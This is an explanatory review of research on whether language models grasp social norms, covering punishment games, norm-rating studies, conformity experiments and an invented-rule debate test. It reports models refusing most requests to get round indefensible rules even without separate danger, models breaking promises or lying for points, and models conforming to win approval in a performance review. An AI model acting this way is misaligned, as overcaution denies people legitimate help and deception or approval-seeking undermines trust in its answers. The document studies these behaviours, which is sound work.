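In the third-party punishment game, which Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher described in 2004, an observer can pay to penalise somebody who shares unfairly with another person. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, used a version in which two players have earned 30 points together. One of them, the divider, splits the points equally (15:15) or in his own favour, up to 20:10, and the recipient has to accept. The observer has 10 points of her own and learns what punishing would cost her this time, from 0 to 9 points. If she pays, the divider loses everything he kept.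 For example, these are the payoffs after an 18:12 split when punishing costs 4 points:

| Observer's choice | Divider | Recipient | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Punish | 0 | 12 | 6 |

If observers punish unequal splits but not equal ones, they are probably reacting to the unfairness. An observer can't earn anything by punishing, and every round has new players, so the divider can't treat her better later. She also can't be trying to even out the other two players' shares, because punishing a 16:14 split widens the gap from 2 points to 14, and even at 20:10 the gap stays the same. Envy is a poor explanation too, because the divider has more than the observer even after an equal split.

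### Four models and a thousand people

Liu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and two DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Of these, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. The study also had 1,159 adult participants, 1,017 of them in the main experiment. Each model was run with 1,017 personas, each giving the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one adult in the main experiment, for a total of 4,068 model agents. This large number makes the results precise for these four models but not representative of other models.

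People punished more often when the split was more unequal, and less often when punishing cost more. All four models punished more than people did. The study's odds ratios imply that where a person would punish half the time, o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 97% and DeepSeek-R1 about 98%.

The models' punishment rose sharply from the 15:15 split to the 16:14 split, then stayed high up to 20:10. They would take all 16 points from a divider who had kept one more than his equal share. They responded less to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing cost more. The human observers responded to cost even though they could spend at most about one US cent per round.

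A sharp threshold is not in itself evidence against norm cognition. A chess move is either legal or illegal, and a player who objects to every illegal move is following the rules well. But the threshold could also come from a stock answer such as "punish unfairness", which Liu and colleagues consider a likely explanation.

### Asking for a feeling

Participants also rated how good or bad they felt, and how strongly, after seeing the split and again after deciding. For unfair splits, worse feelings were correlated with more punishment, at −0.19 in people and −0.73 in o3-mini after controlling for cost. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues compared decisions with and without these ratings. Asking for ratings increased punishment by about as much in o3-mini as in people, and by more in every other model.

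Liu and colleagues' experiment does not rule out that the models merely inherited a link between emotion and punishment from training text. They conclude that it does, and that the models use something like emotion to decide. But a model that has to rate its feelings first writes down a strongly negative number, and then decides with that number in its context. If it has learned from stories that angry people punish, the number makes punishment more likely, so an inherited link would produce the same result.

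Inserting ratings the model had not produced could test this. If an invented rating increased punishment as much as the model's own, the written number would be enough to explain the effect. Liu and colleagues did check that people weren't just responding to having a task before the decision. Some participants solved sums on the same grid instead of rating their feelings, and this did not increase punishment. The main results include no such comparison for the models.

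*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar effect in the ultimatum game, where one player offers another a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Most models refused unfair offers more often after the researchers induced sadness or disgust. Psychologists had already reported this effect in people, so the models may have learned it from those reports.

### Do models grow up?

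Liu and colleagues compare the differences between models to child development. They think children start with all-or-nothing, emotional reactions and gradually learn to weigh costs. They place GPT-3.5 first in this sequence, then DeepSeek-V3, then the two reasoning models, which behaved most like adults.

However, the sequence doesn't match the order in which the models came out. OpenAI released o3-mini, the most human-like of the four, in January 2025, before DeepSeek released the tested versions of V3 in March and R1 in May. The comparison with child development also fits only half of the results. Sensitivity to cost became more human-like along the sequence, but emotion influenced GPT-3.5 the least and the reasoning models the most. If the models were developing like children, emotion should have influenced the earliest one the most.

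The study included no children, and a change in models' behaviour that resembles one in children could have a different cause. Children learn about costs partly by losing things they wanted to keep, whereas a reasoning model may respond more to costs because it is better at working out payoffs.

### Does reasoning make models less willing to punish?

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, ran almost the same game with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unequal splits with little regard to cost, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, rarely punished. LLaMA-3-8B, from Meta, punished often but distinguished less between degrees of unfairness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o behaved most like people. This is surprising because GPT-3.5 was the least human-like model in Liu and colleagues'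 study, which shared two researchers with this one. The two studies used different personas and human samples, so the results may depend heavily on such details.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning. In its bystander game, three players start with 100 points each. One player takes points from another, gaining 30 while the victim loses 50. The model, as the third player, can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. In another game, the model is the victim. It has given its partner 50 points, which were doubled, and the partner has given nothing. The model can again give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model.

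| Model | Punished as bystander | Punished as victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 13 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 59 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 81 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100 | 79 |

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts in both games. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning favours individual gain. OpenAI's o1 contributed to a group project in only 20 of 100 trials, while GPT-4o contributed in 96. But reasoning doesn't always make models less likely to punish on others' behalf. DeepSeek-R1 punished in every bystander trial, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also punished more as a bystander with its reasoning mode on.

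GPT-4o punished in nearly every trial as a bystander but rarely as a victim, whereas the chimpanzees punished only those who stole their own food. GPT-4o may have lacked a victim's usual selfish motive because losing points didn't matter to it. But the offences also differed, and taking from someone is arguably worse than failing to give.

Li and Shirado's results also allow a rough check of whether models follow the standard they enforce. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. DeepSeek-R1 never gave, and DeepSeek-V3 gave in only three of 100 trials. Yet when they were victims, they punished a partner who hadn't given, in 79 and 90 trials respectively. On Wedgwood's account, somebody who thinks people ought to give is committed to giving too. The games aren't identical, because the prompt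 for victims stated that the model had already given, and people also break rules they enforce. Still, the difference suggests that the models' punishments and their own choices don't come from a single attitude towards giving.

### When the game goes on

The public goods game tests whether punishment keeps a group cooperating. In the usual version, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one she puts in, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In human experiments, contributions decline when nobody can punish, but stay high when players can pay to reduce each other's earnings.

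In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran this game with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A player could pay one token to remove three from another. The option to punish raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

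In three of the six model sizes, higher contributors received more punishment. At 1.5 billion parameters, each extra token a player contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment points. Two sizes showed almost no such pattern, and the largest model punished low contributors instead. Teo warns that the pattern is unstable. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model targeted low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the whole game. The finding that punishment did not raise contributions is therefore more reliable than the finding that models punish high contributors.

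Revenge doesn't explain why the models punished high contributors, since the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to what it handed out in the next. Some people punish high contributors too, and one explanation is that free riders are taking revenge on those who punished them. The word "punishment" doesn't seem to explain the drop in contributions either, since Teo also called the penalty a "deduction", a "fee" or just "points", with no consistent effect.

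*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested models from several developers. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible, in one case by about half of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

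Part of the difference from people may be that several of Bin Tareaf's models contributed nearly everything even without punishment, so their contributions could hardly rise. But that doesn't explain why contributions fell, and it doesn't apply to Teo's largest model, which contributed only 8 of its 20 tokens in the final round without punishment and 7.5 with it.

Punishment can help or harm language models in these games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents repeatedly decided how much to give each other. With the option to punish, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents used it sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources. Horiguchi and colleagues ran a simulation with agents prompted to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and those who punished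 cheating were punished for it.

Reasoning seems to reduce contributions even when players can punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied public goods games with costly sanctions and found contribution rates of 69–94% in traditional models and 27–63% in reasoning models, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026).

### Recall, or different models?

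Models may do as expected in the one-shot game because their training data describes it, and fail in the repeated game because they have to respond to events. But researchers have written a great deal about the repeated game too, so a model that only reproduced published results should have contributed more when punishment was possible. The general finding that people punish unfair dividers may be easier to reproduce than the course of a ten-round game. Teo similarly thinks that models retrieve a strategy for a type of game and stick to it. Even when he told the 32-billion-parameter model that it was in the final round, it nearly always contributed its usual amount.

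The comparison also mixes up differences between games with differences between models. The models that punished most in the one-shot games included large ones such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Teo and Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on their own hardware, and Bin Tareaf says his results don't establish how the leading models behave. Qwen-2.5-7B, which played both kinds of game, already punished rarely in the one-shot game. Researchers would have to run the same strong model in both games to find out whether the repeated game explains the difference. There seem to be no published results yet from the third-party game for the strongest models of 2026.

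The two games also measure different things. The result of the one-shot game depends only on the observer's decision, but contributions in the repeated game rise only if punished players respond. Even consistent enforcers would fail to raise contributions if free riders ignored the penalties. Teo's main result is therefore evidence that punishment did not maintain a norm of contributing in these groups, but it is weaker evidence about whether any one model treats free riding as wrong. Whom the model punishes is better evidence on that question, but Teo's results on this are unstable.

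### What do the points cost?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models have no real stakes. A person who gives up nine of her ten points to punish a slightly unfair split may care a lot about fairness, but a model may do the same because the points don't matter to it.

Bin Tareaf tested whether models follow payoffs by changing the ultimatum game so that refusing an offer earned 40 points. To maximize points, a player should then refuse anything below 40. Only one of the 12 models, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold there. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to that of people, who typically refuse less than a third of the total. It seems to have applied a human threshold it had learned, even though a threshold of 40 would have earned more points.

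Prompts can make models give more weight to points. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports that telling agents to maximise their final earnings left contributions near zero in a public goods game with punishment. Newer models can also play for points. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash broke public promises out of self-interest, but rarely lied when lying would hurt both themselves and the group. The average rates of such lies were 3% for GPT-5 and 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a model may pursue points only because players in a game do so.

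*In Search of Machine Normativity* suggests a behavioural test: an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened. Researchers could look for such a stake before running a punishment game. For example, an agent might have a limited number of steps to finish a task, and punishing could use up some of them. If the agent normally saved steps when it was running short, it would have a stake in the steps it used to punish.

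### A familiar game with punishment on the menu

Training text describes the third-party game, so researchers need versions in which the usual answer is wrong. They could tell the observer that the divider did two-thirds of the work, so that a 20:10 split matches what each player contributed. A model that still punished everything except an equal split would probably be applying a formula, while one that changed its judgement would be responding to the reason for the split.

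The prompt also suggests punishment. In Li and Shirado's bystander game, the only options were to remove points from the taker or do nothing, and the penalty was always listed first. The order of options can matter a great deal. In Bin Tareaf's version of the prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. GPT-4o's behaviour as a victim shows that it doesn't always pick the first option. But neither result shows how often a model would think of punishing if the prompt didn't suggest it.

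In 30 runs described in *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have. They proposed penalties for an overseer or the simulation itself to administer, but never proposed that members pay to punish each other. This doesn't show that the agents had no interest in enforcing rules, since people also leave much punishment to authorities. It does suggest that models in other experiments pay to punish partly because the experimenter gives them that option.

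Disapproval can also affect a model's choices when the prompt doesn't suggest punishment. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), participants could share up to 30 cents with a "Person X" who either judged people using statistics about their groups or treated the groups as equal. The median gift from people was nothing in the first condition and 15 cents in the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave these amounts every time, while GPT-4o's median was 15 cents in both. However, withholding a gift saves money, so the game can't show that a model would give anything up to enforce a norm.

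## Whether language models separate the common from the required

Punishment games show how a model uses an option given in its prompt, but not whether it can tell a broken rule from an unusual act. Children often miss this distinction and treat common behaviour as required. Researchers can test language models for it directly by asking them what people do and what people ought to do, then comparing their answers with human ones.

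### Rating 555 situations

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or belching, with 15 settings, such as a church or a job interview. A sample of 555 Americans rated how appropriate the combinations were from 0 to 9, with each person rating 50 and each combination receiving about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give.

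The score for each model and each person was the mean absolute error, the average distance between their ratings and the group's averages. If the group gives singing on a bus an average of 4 and someone rates it 6, that person's error for that item is 2.

| Model | Average error | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
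| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

People could give only whole numbers, but rounding the models' answers made little difference. A bigger problem is that the models estimated an average while people gave their own opinions. If three people rate a situation 3, 5 and 7, the average is 5, and two of them are two points off even though neither has misjudged what others think. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is an estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but people also really disagree about things like kissing in a cinema.

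A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this problem by giving 320 people and six models the same estimation task. The models still clearly beat the average person.

The models also share mistakes. In the 2025 study, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. People gave reading in church an average of 6.4, presumably thinking of hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about four points too low. All four models rated mumbling at the movies too harshly, although it may be the politest way to talk there. They rated kissing there too leniently, perhaps because couples in films and novels do it so often. In the follow-up, averaging people's estimates made them much more accurate because mistakes differed from person to person. Averaging the models' estimates hardly helped.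 Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

These studies show that models can estimate well what Americans find appropriate, but provide little evidence about whether models separate the common from the required. Most appropriate behaviour is also common, so a model could do well by estimating how often people do each thing. Behaviours whose frequency and appropriateness differ, such as fiddling with a phone in class, are more informative. Researchers could ask models how common each of the 555 combinations is, and check whether the models' estimates of appropriateness still predict people's ratings after controlling for frequency.

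### Ninety societies

Norms belong to communities, so knowing about norms includes knowing where they differ. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

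All four models made the societies look too similar. Their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. Their estimates were also often wrong about which societies were stricter. For a given situation, the correlation between estimates and survey results across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33.

The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Prompting in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their answers for the United States.

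The survey's samples were not representative, and about 70% of respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so they weren't just avoiding extreme numbers.

So the models are good at identifying which acts people generally approve of, but poor at identifying which communities hold which norms. This isn't evidence that they lack norm cognition, since few people could describe the everyday norms of 90 societies. It does suggest that the models' performance depends on what people write down, as the text confound predicts.

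### What bystanders would do and should do

*Beyond Right and Wrong* separated the two kinds of norm by asking about reactions to violations. Its 450 scenarios came from everyday situations on Reddit, such as a man wearing his friend's underwear. The 871 human raters chose among eight reactions, including doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the offender and praising him. They chose once for what an observer would do and once for what an observer should do, with separate answers for close friends and family, acquaintances, and strangers.

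Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, made the same choices. The researchers then reduced every answer to whether the observer would impose a sanction, counting gossip and avoidance as sanctions. They scored the models by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

| Observer | Average F1 for "would" | Average F1 for "should" |
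|---|---|---|
| Close friends and family | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Acquaintances | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The paper gives higher averages for "would" elsewhere (0.8 and 0.7), so the size of the gap is uncertain. It interprets the results to mean that models are better at extracting regularities in behaviour from text than at representing the expectations behind them.

The scores don't establish this, partly because nobody observed what bystanders did. The "would" answers are people's expectations too, and the paper notes that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms.

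The gap could also come from the scoring, because F1 depends on how common the predicted answer is. Suppose a model catches 80% of sanctions and wrongly predicts a sanction in 30% of the other cases. Its F1 for sanctions is 0.83 if raters choose a sanction 70% of the time, but 0.71 if they choose one 40% of the time. Raters expected observers to gossip but mostly thought they shouldn't, so sanctions were probably rarer among the "should" answers. Raters may also have disagreed more about what observers should do than about what they would do, which would lower any predictor's score. It would be fairer to measure how far the models fall short of a human rater on each question.

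The models' answers also suggest that they have learned more than regularities. When the question changed from "would" to "should", their answers shifted from gossip towards open confrontation, while people preferred restraint in both cases. We would not expect a model that had learned only what people usually do to change its answer. These models seem to distinguish the two questions but are wrong about what people think bystanders should do.

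### Right, usual, and what the model says it would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows the distinction more clearly. The researchers described someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and varied how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the offender. They asked six models one of three questions: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?"

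On average, the models chose reporting as the right thing to do in over 90% of cases, but predicted that people would report in only about half. These predictions also depended much more on who the offender was than the judgments of what was right did. For example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for a serious burglary, but that people don't, because of loyalty. When asked what they would do themselves, the models again chose reporting in over 90% of cases.

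The models didn't conclude that an action was optional just because most people don't do it. Many four-year-olds would find that distinction hard. But the questions stated the distinction explicitly, which a test with an invented norm would not do.

It is also unclear how accurate the models were about what people do. Four annotators checked 80 of the cases, but they judged whether someone should report the crime, not whether people do report it. The models also only answered that they would report it, and because of post-training, "yes, I would report it" may only repeat their answer about what is right.

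Adults partly blend the common with the good, as in the experiment with the fictional hunting tool. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar blend in GPT-4. They asked it for the average amount of something, such as hours of television a day, then for the ideal amount, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, this last answer was on the ideal side of the average.

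This result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4's first number was close to 3 for most categories. It gave 3.2 for hours of sleep a night and 3.7 for calories a day. The calories answer counted as a shift towards the ideal because GPT-4 put the average at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000. Any category with a high average and a lower ideal would have counted the same way, even if the ideal had no influence.

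A second experiment is more convincing. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and listed how many hours 100 people spent on it, with a grade for each. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but the number it picked shifted towards the hours with better grades. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers another reason why a model's picks might not match an average it knows, which is that post-training introduces a fault in how models choose an answer. That fault could explain the repeated threes, but not why GPT-4's number for glubbing moved with the grades.

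### What post-training changes

Researchers can also study the effect of post-training by comparing a model before and after it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models this way. The researchers gave each model the record of a game up to a certain point and measured the probability it assigned to each of the human player's possible choices.

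In games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money, language models without post-training predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions did in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained versions predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The same reversal occurred within bargaining games, where the post-trained versions predicted better in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round but in only 4 of 86 from the second round on.

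Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models "normative". They use the word both for behaviour that people approve of, such as cooperating, and for what a theory of rational choice recommends. They measure the second by how close a prediction is to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own.

These two meanings can conflict. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, most raters would presumably approve of cooperating, but the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. In the lotteries, the chooser has nobody to cooperate with and no duty to pick one gamble over another. So "normative" in this paper describes which human choices the model predicts, not whether it represents any act as required.

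Post-training seems to shift a model's expectations towards tidy behaviour and away from the grudges and favours that build up over a long game. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* would suggest a different explanation, that post-training simply damages the probabilities a model assigns to answers. But general damage should also have hurt the post-trained models in one-shot games, where they did better.

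*Beyond Right and Wrong* tested "would" and "should" only on post-trained models, so the models' exaggerated picture of punishment may come from human writing, from post-training, or from both. Running the same questions on versions of the open models from before post-training would help separate these sources.

### Giving way to approval or to information

Research on conformity uses "normative" in yet another sense, for going along with others because of how they will react rather than because they may know better. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues couldn't separate these two kinds of conformity, because its questions had correct answers and the majority's opinion was therefore also evidence about the right answer.

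*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a question with no correct answer. A model took part in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt stated that the model preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. The researchers varied a single sentence, which stated either that everyone would see each person's vote or that the ballot was secret.

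When four colleagues disagreed with them, four of the six models gave up their preference more often if the vote was public. Public voting made little difference to GPT-5.1, but it conformed much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. All the models except Llama 3.1 8B also conformed more when their colleagues had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting.

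The colleagues' opinions were the same in the public and secret votes, so what they knew about the fruit can't explain the difference. This control is an improvement on earlier studies. However, the evidence is weaker than the 120 repetitions per condition suggest. Five of the six models ran at settings that make a model give nearly the same answer every time, and the prompts in the paper all concern the same choice of fruit. A differently worded sentence about the ballot might have changed the result.

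The text confound also applies, because the model may have learned from stories and psychology textbooks that people conform when others are watching. The experiment ended with the model's vote, so no one approved or disapproved of it.

Bito et al. also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. Up to about the 25th layer, making the vote public and giving the colleagues in the prompt extra knowledge changed this activity in different directions. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity may therefore have different mechanisms. But the two changes also put different sentences in different parts of the prompt, which could be enough to explain the difference. Changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the ballot paper, would show how much difference to expect from wording alone.

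A better behavioural test would make approval and information favour different choices. Suppose colleagues who have seen the room recommend the banana but will never find out how the model voted, while colleagues who know nothing about the room want the apple and will see the vote. A model swayed by information should choose the banana, and one swayed by approval should choose the apple. If the ballot then becomes secret, only the second model has a reason to switch.

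The test would be stronger still if the prompt didn't mention approval and the model had to discover over several meetings that people who vote against certain colleagues lose something, such as their say in the next decision. A model could still pass without thinking that anyone ought to choose the apple, just as the monkey eats the local corn only to avoid a beating.

### Correcting others unasked

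In all these tests, somebody asks the model for an answer, whereas the children who scolded Max spoke up on their own. There seems to be no published experiment that tests whether language models correct or teach an offender unasked and includes a control condition in which the same act breaks no rule, though some studies of group chats come close.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested six models by placing each in chats where another model played all the other members, who followed an unstated rule. In one chat, members responded to bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. When the tested model broke the rule, the others reacted. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed its behaviour after 84% of these reactions, and Mistral Medium 3.1 after 58%. Across all six models, the rate was 80% after direct criticism and 61% after mockery.

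Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also tended to break the rule less after their first mistake if they had seen more examples of others following it. The four open-weight models showed no such tendency. All six often kept writing informally in groups that used formal titles, so a model's habits could override what the group expected.

This shows how models respond to enforcement, but not whether they enforce rules themselves. In about 2% of the 6,000 conversations, however, another member broke the rule by mistake. The model could have objected on those roughly 120 occasions, so reading the transcripts would be an easy first test.

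*LoSoNA* (2026) includes an example of a model that did object. In a chat between friends who train together, Marco keeps mocking other people's running, and several friends tell him off. When he then mocks Chloe, Qwen2.5-72B tells him "that's enough" without being asked to step in. This is protest on someone else's behalf, but the model may have been copying the earlier rebukes. The protest would be better evidence if the model also objected in a chat where nobody had rebuked Marco, and stayed quiet in one where the friends enjoyed teasing each other.

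Refusing to help a rule-breaker is a milder form of enforcement, and models do it often. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested 18 model configurations with requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise indefensible. The models refused 75% of the requests, including ones that posed no separate danger. They usually discussed why the rule didn't deserve obedience, but generally still didn't help. Their opinion of a rule therefore seems to have little influence on whether they uphold it, which is hard to reconcile with a single attitude behind both. A model also has to respond to a request somehow, whereas a child watching Max could say nothing.

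An experiment closer to the daxing game would give the model an unrelated job, such as keeping score, while the players enforce a rule among themselves. One player would then break the rule, and in a control game the same move would be allowed. To test for teaching, researchers could add a newcomer and record whether the model explains the rule. Silence would be hard to interpret, because developers train assistants to stick to their task. The researchers could therefore ask the model later to choose a partner for the next game and see whether it avoids the player who broke the rule.

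## Tests with unfamiliar norms and with agents trained without text

Researchers can reduce the text confound by testing language models on newly invented norms. A model's training text may include thousands of accounts of queue-jumping, but it can't include a rule that researchers have only just made up. Researchers can also reduce the confound by studying agents that have never learned from text.

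### A debate with a hidden rule

In *Reading the Room*, Andrea Wynn and colleagues put a newcomer into a group of language models that debate difficult multiple-choice questions. The two established members share a rule about how to write messages, but nobody explains it to the newcomer. If the newcomer's last message followed the rule, the members share their answers and reasoning. If it didn't, they send only "No response." Working out the rule helps the newcomer because it gets more questions right when it can read the others' reasoning.

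The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and both members were OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. They debated 50 questions. At first, the newcomer mostly watched the members talk to each other, and later it mostly took part.

Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules. Most, such as including a check mark or using the word "true" exactly twice, came from a test of how well models follow instructions. Ten involved made-up words, such as starting every message with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The researchers wanted rules that no model could have learned in training. The rules with made-up words meet that requirement, but some of the others don't. Chatbots often write three or more paragraphs or open with "Great question!", so a newcomer could follow these rules out of habit. The rule requiring at least three paragraphs had the highest compliance, at 66%.

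In the simplest condition, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the rule, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, played the role, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. But its instructions didn't refer to a rule. They were to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage, which a model could easily take as advice to be more polite. The result shows that the newcomer didn't discover the rule unprompted, but it is weaker evidence that the newcomer couldn't have found the rule if it had known to look for one.

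Wynn and colleagues then tried adding four kinds of what they call a normative module, which edits the newcomer's message before the others see it.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Edits the message to match the patterns in past conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule behind past conversations, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Looks for the simplest rule that separates members' messages from newcomer messages that got no response |
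| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member takes the rule to be, and combines the estimates |

The modules generally helped, but the results depended heavily on the model that ran them. Messages followed the rule 69% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the best of the four modules, averaging 61%, although it never produces an explicit rule.

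These figures reflect both whether a model has found a rule and whether it can carry it out. Messages followed rules about an exact number of words or paragraphs only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for similar rules that set a minimum. A model that knows it must write "true" exactly twice can still miscount. Other differences are harder to explain. Using Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the rule, but began with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the rule required that instead. The two rules are equally simple, so the gap is weak evidence of how well the model can infer norms.

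### Copying the quirks as well

One experiment gave individual members quirks that the group did not enforce. For example, the rule might be to include a lightning bolt, while one member also regularly used a star. A newcomer that understood what the group enforced could leave out the star.

The newcomers mostly copied quirks along with the rule. The better a combination of module and model was at following the rule, the more it copied quirks, and many combinations copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which use information about how members treat the newcomer, copied quirks somewhat less.

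Part of this may come from how Wynn and colleagues counted copying, which they recorded whenever the newcomer reproduced at least one of the quirks. If there are three quirks and a newcomer copies each of them independently 30% of the time, it copies at least one in 66% of its messages (1 − 0.7³). It could therefore follow the rule more often than it copied any single quirk and still appear to prefer quirks.

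Copying a harmless quirk can also be sensible. A newcomer that isn't sure whether the group requires the lightning bolt or the star can include both and be let in either way. Similarly, a tourist who copies everything the locals do at a temple may not be confused about which parts matter.

However, the modules' descriptions of the rule suggest that they were often confused. In the example with the lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, the star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", but only the lightning bolt was a rule. In another debate, the rule was to include a star, and the Contrastive module described only a member's habit of writing "velmish". Caution can explain why a newcomer copies too much, but not why a module describes the wrong rule.

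Direct Edit was instructed to make messages consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations. Quirks are such patterns, so its copying shows only that it followed instructions. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules were instructed to find the smallest rule that fits the evidence, so their copying is better evidence that they failed to identify the norm. But the Contrastive module was also handicapped because its final edit had to be plain text with "no special characters", and 16 of the 48 rules required a symbol or an emoji.

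### When copying costs words

Children copy a useless step less often when it damages something. Wynn and colleagues tested whether models would also copy more selectively when copying had a drawback. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members wordy quirks, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or setting out the reasoning in twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit.

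Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half. The drops were largest for the combinations that had copied most in the earlier experiment, so Wynn and colleagues infer that these kept copying and ran out of words. They conclude that current models mimic behaviour well but can't tell which behaviour a group enforces.

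This conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The sonnets and numbered steps also made the members' messages longer and more distracting, which could have made the rule harder to spot. The word limit left less room for reasoning, and if the simulation cut messages off at 200 words, it would also have removed any word the rule required at the end of a longer message. Researchers could separate these causes by testing the word limit and the wordy quirks separately and counting how often the newcomer copies the members' quirks in each case.

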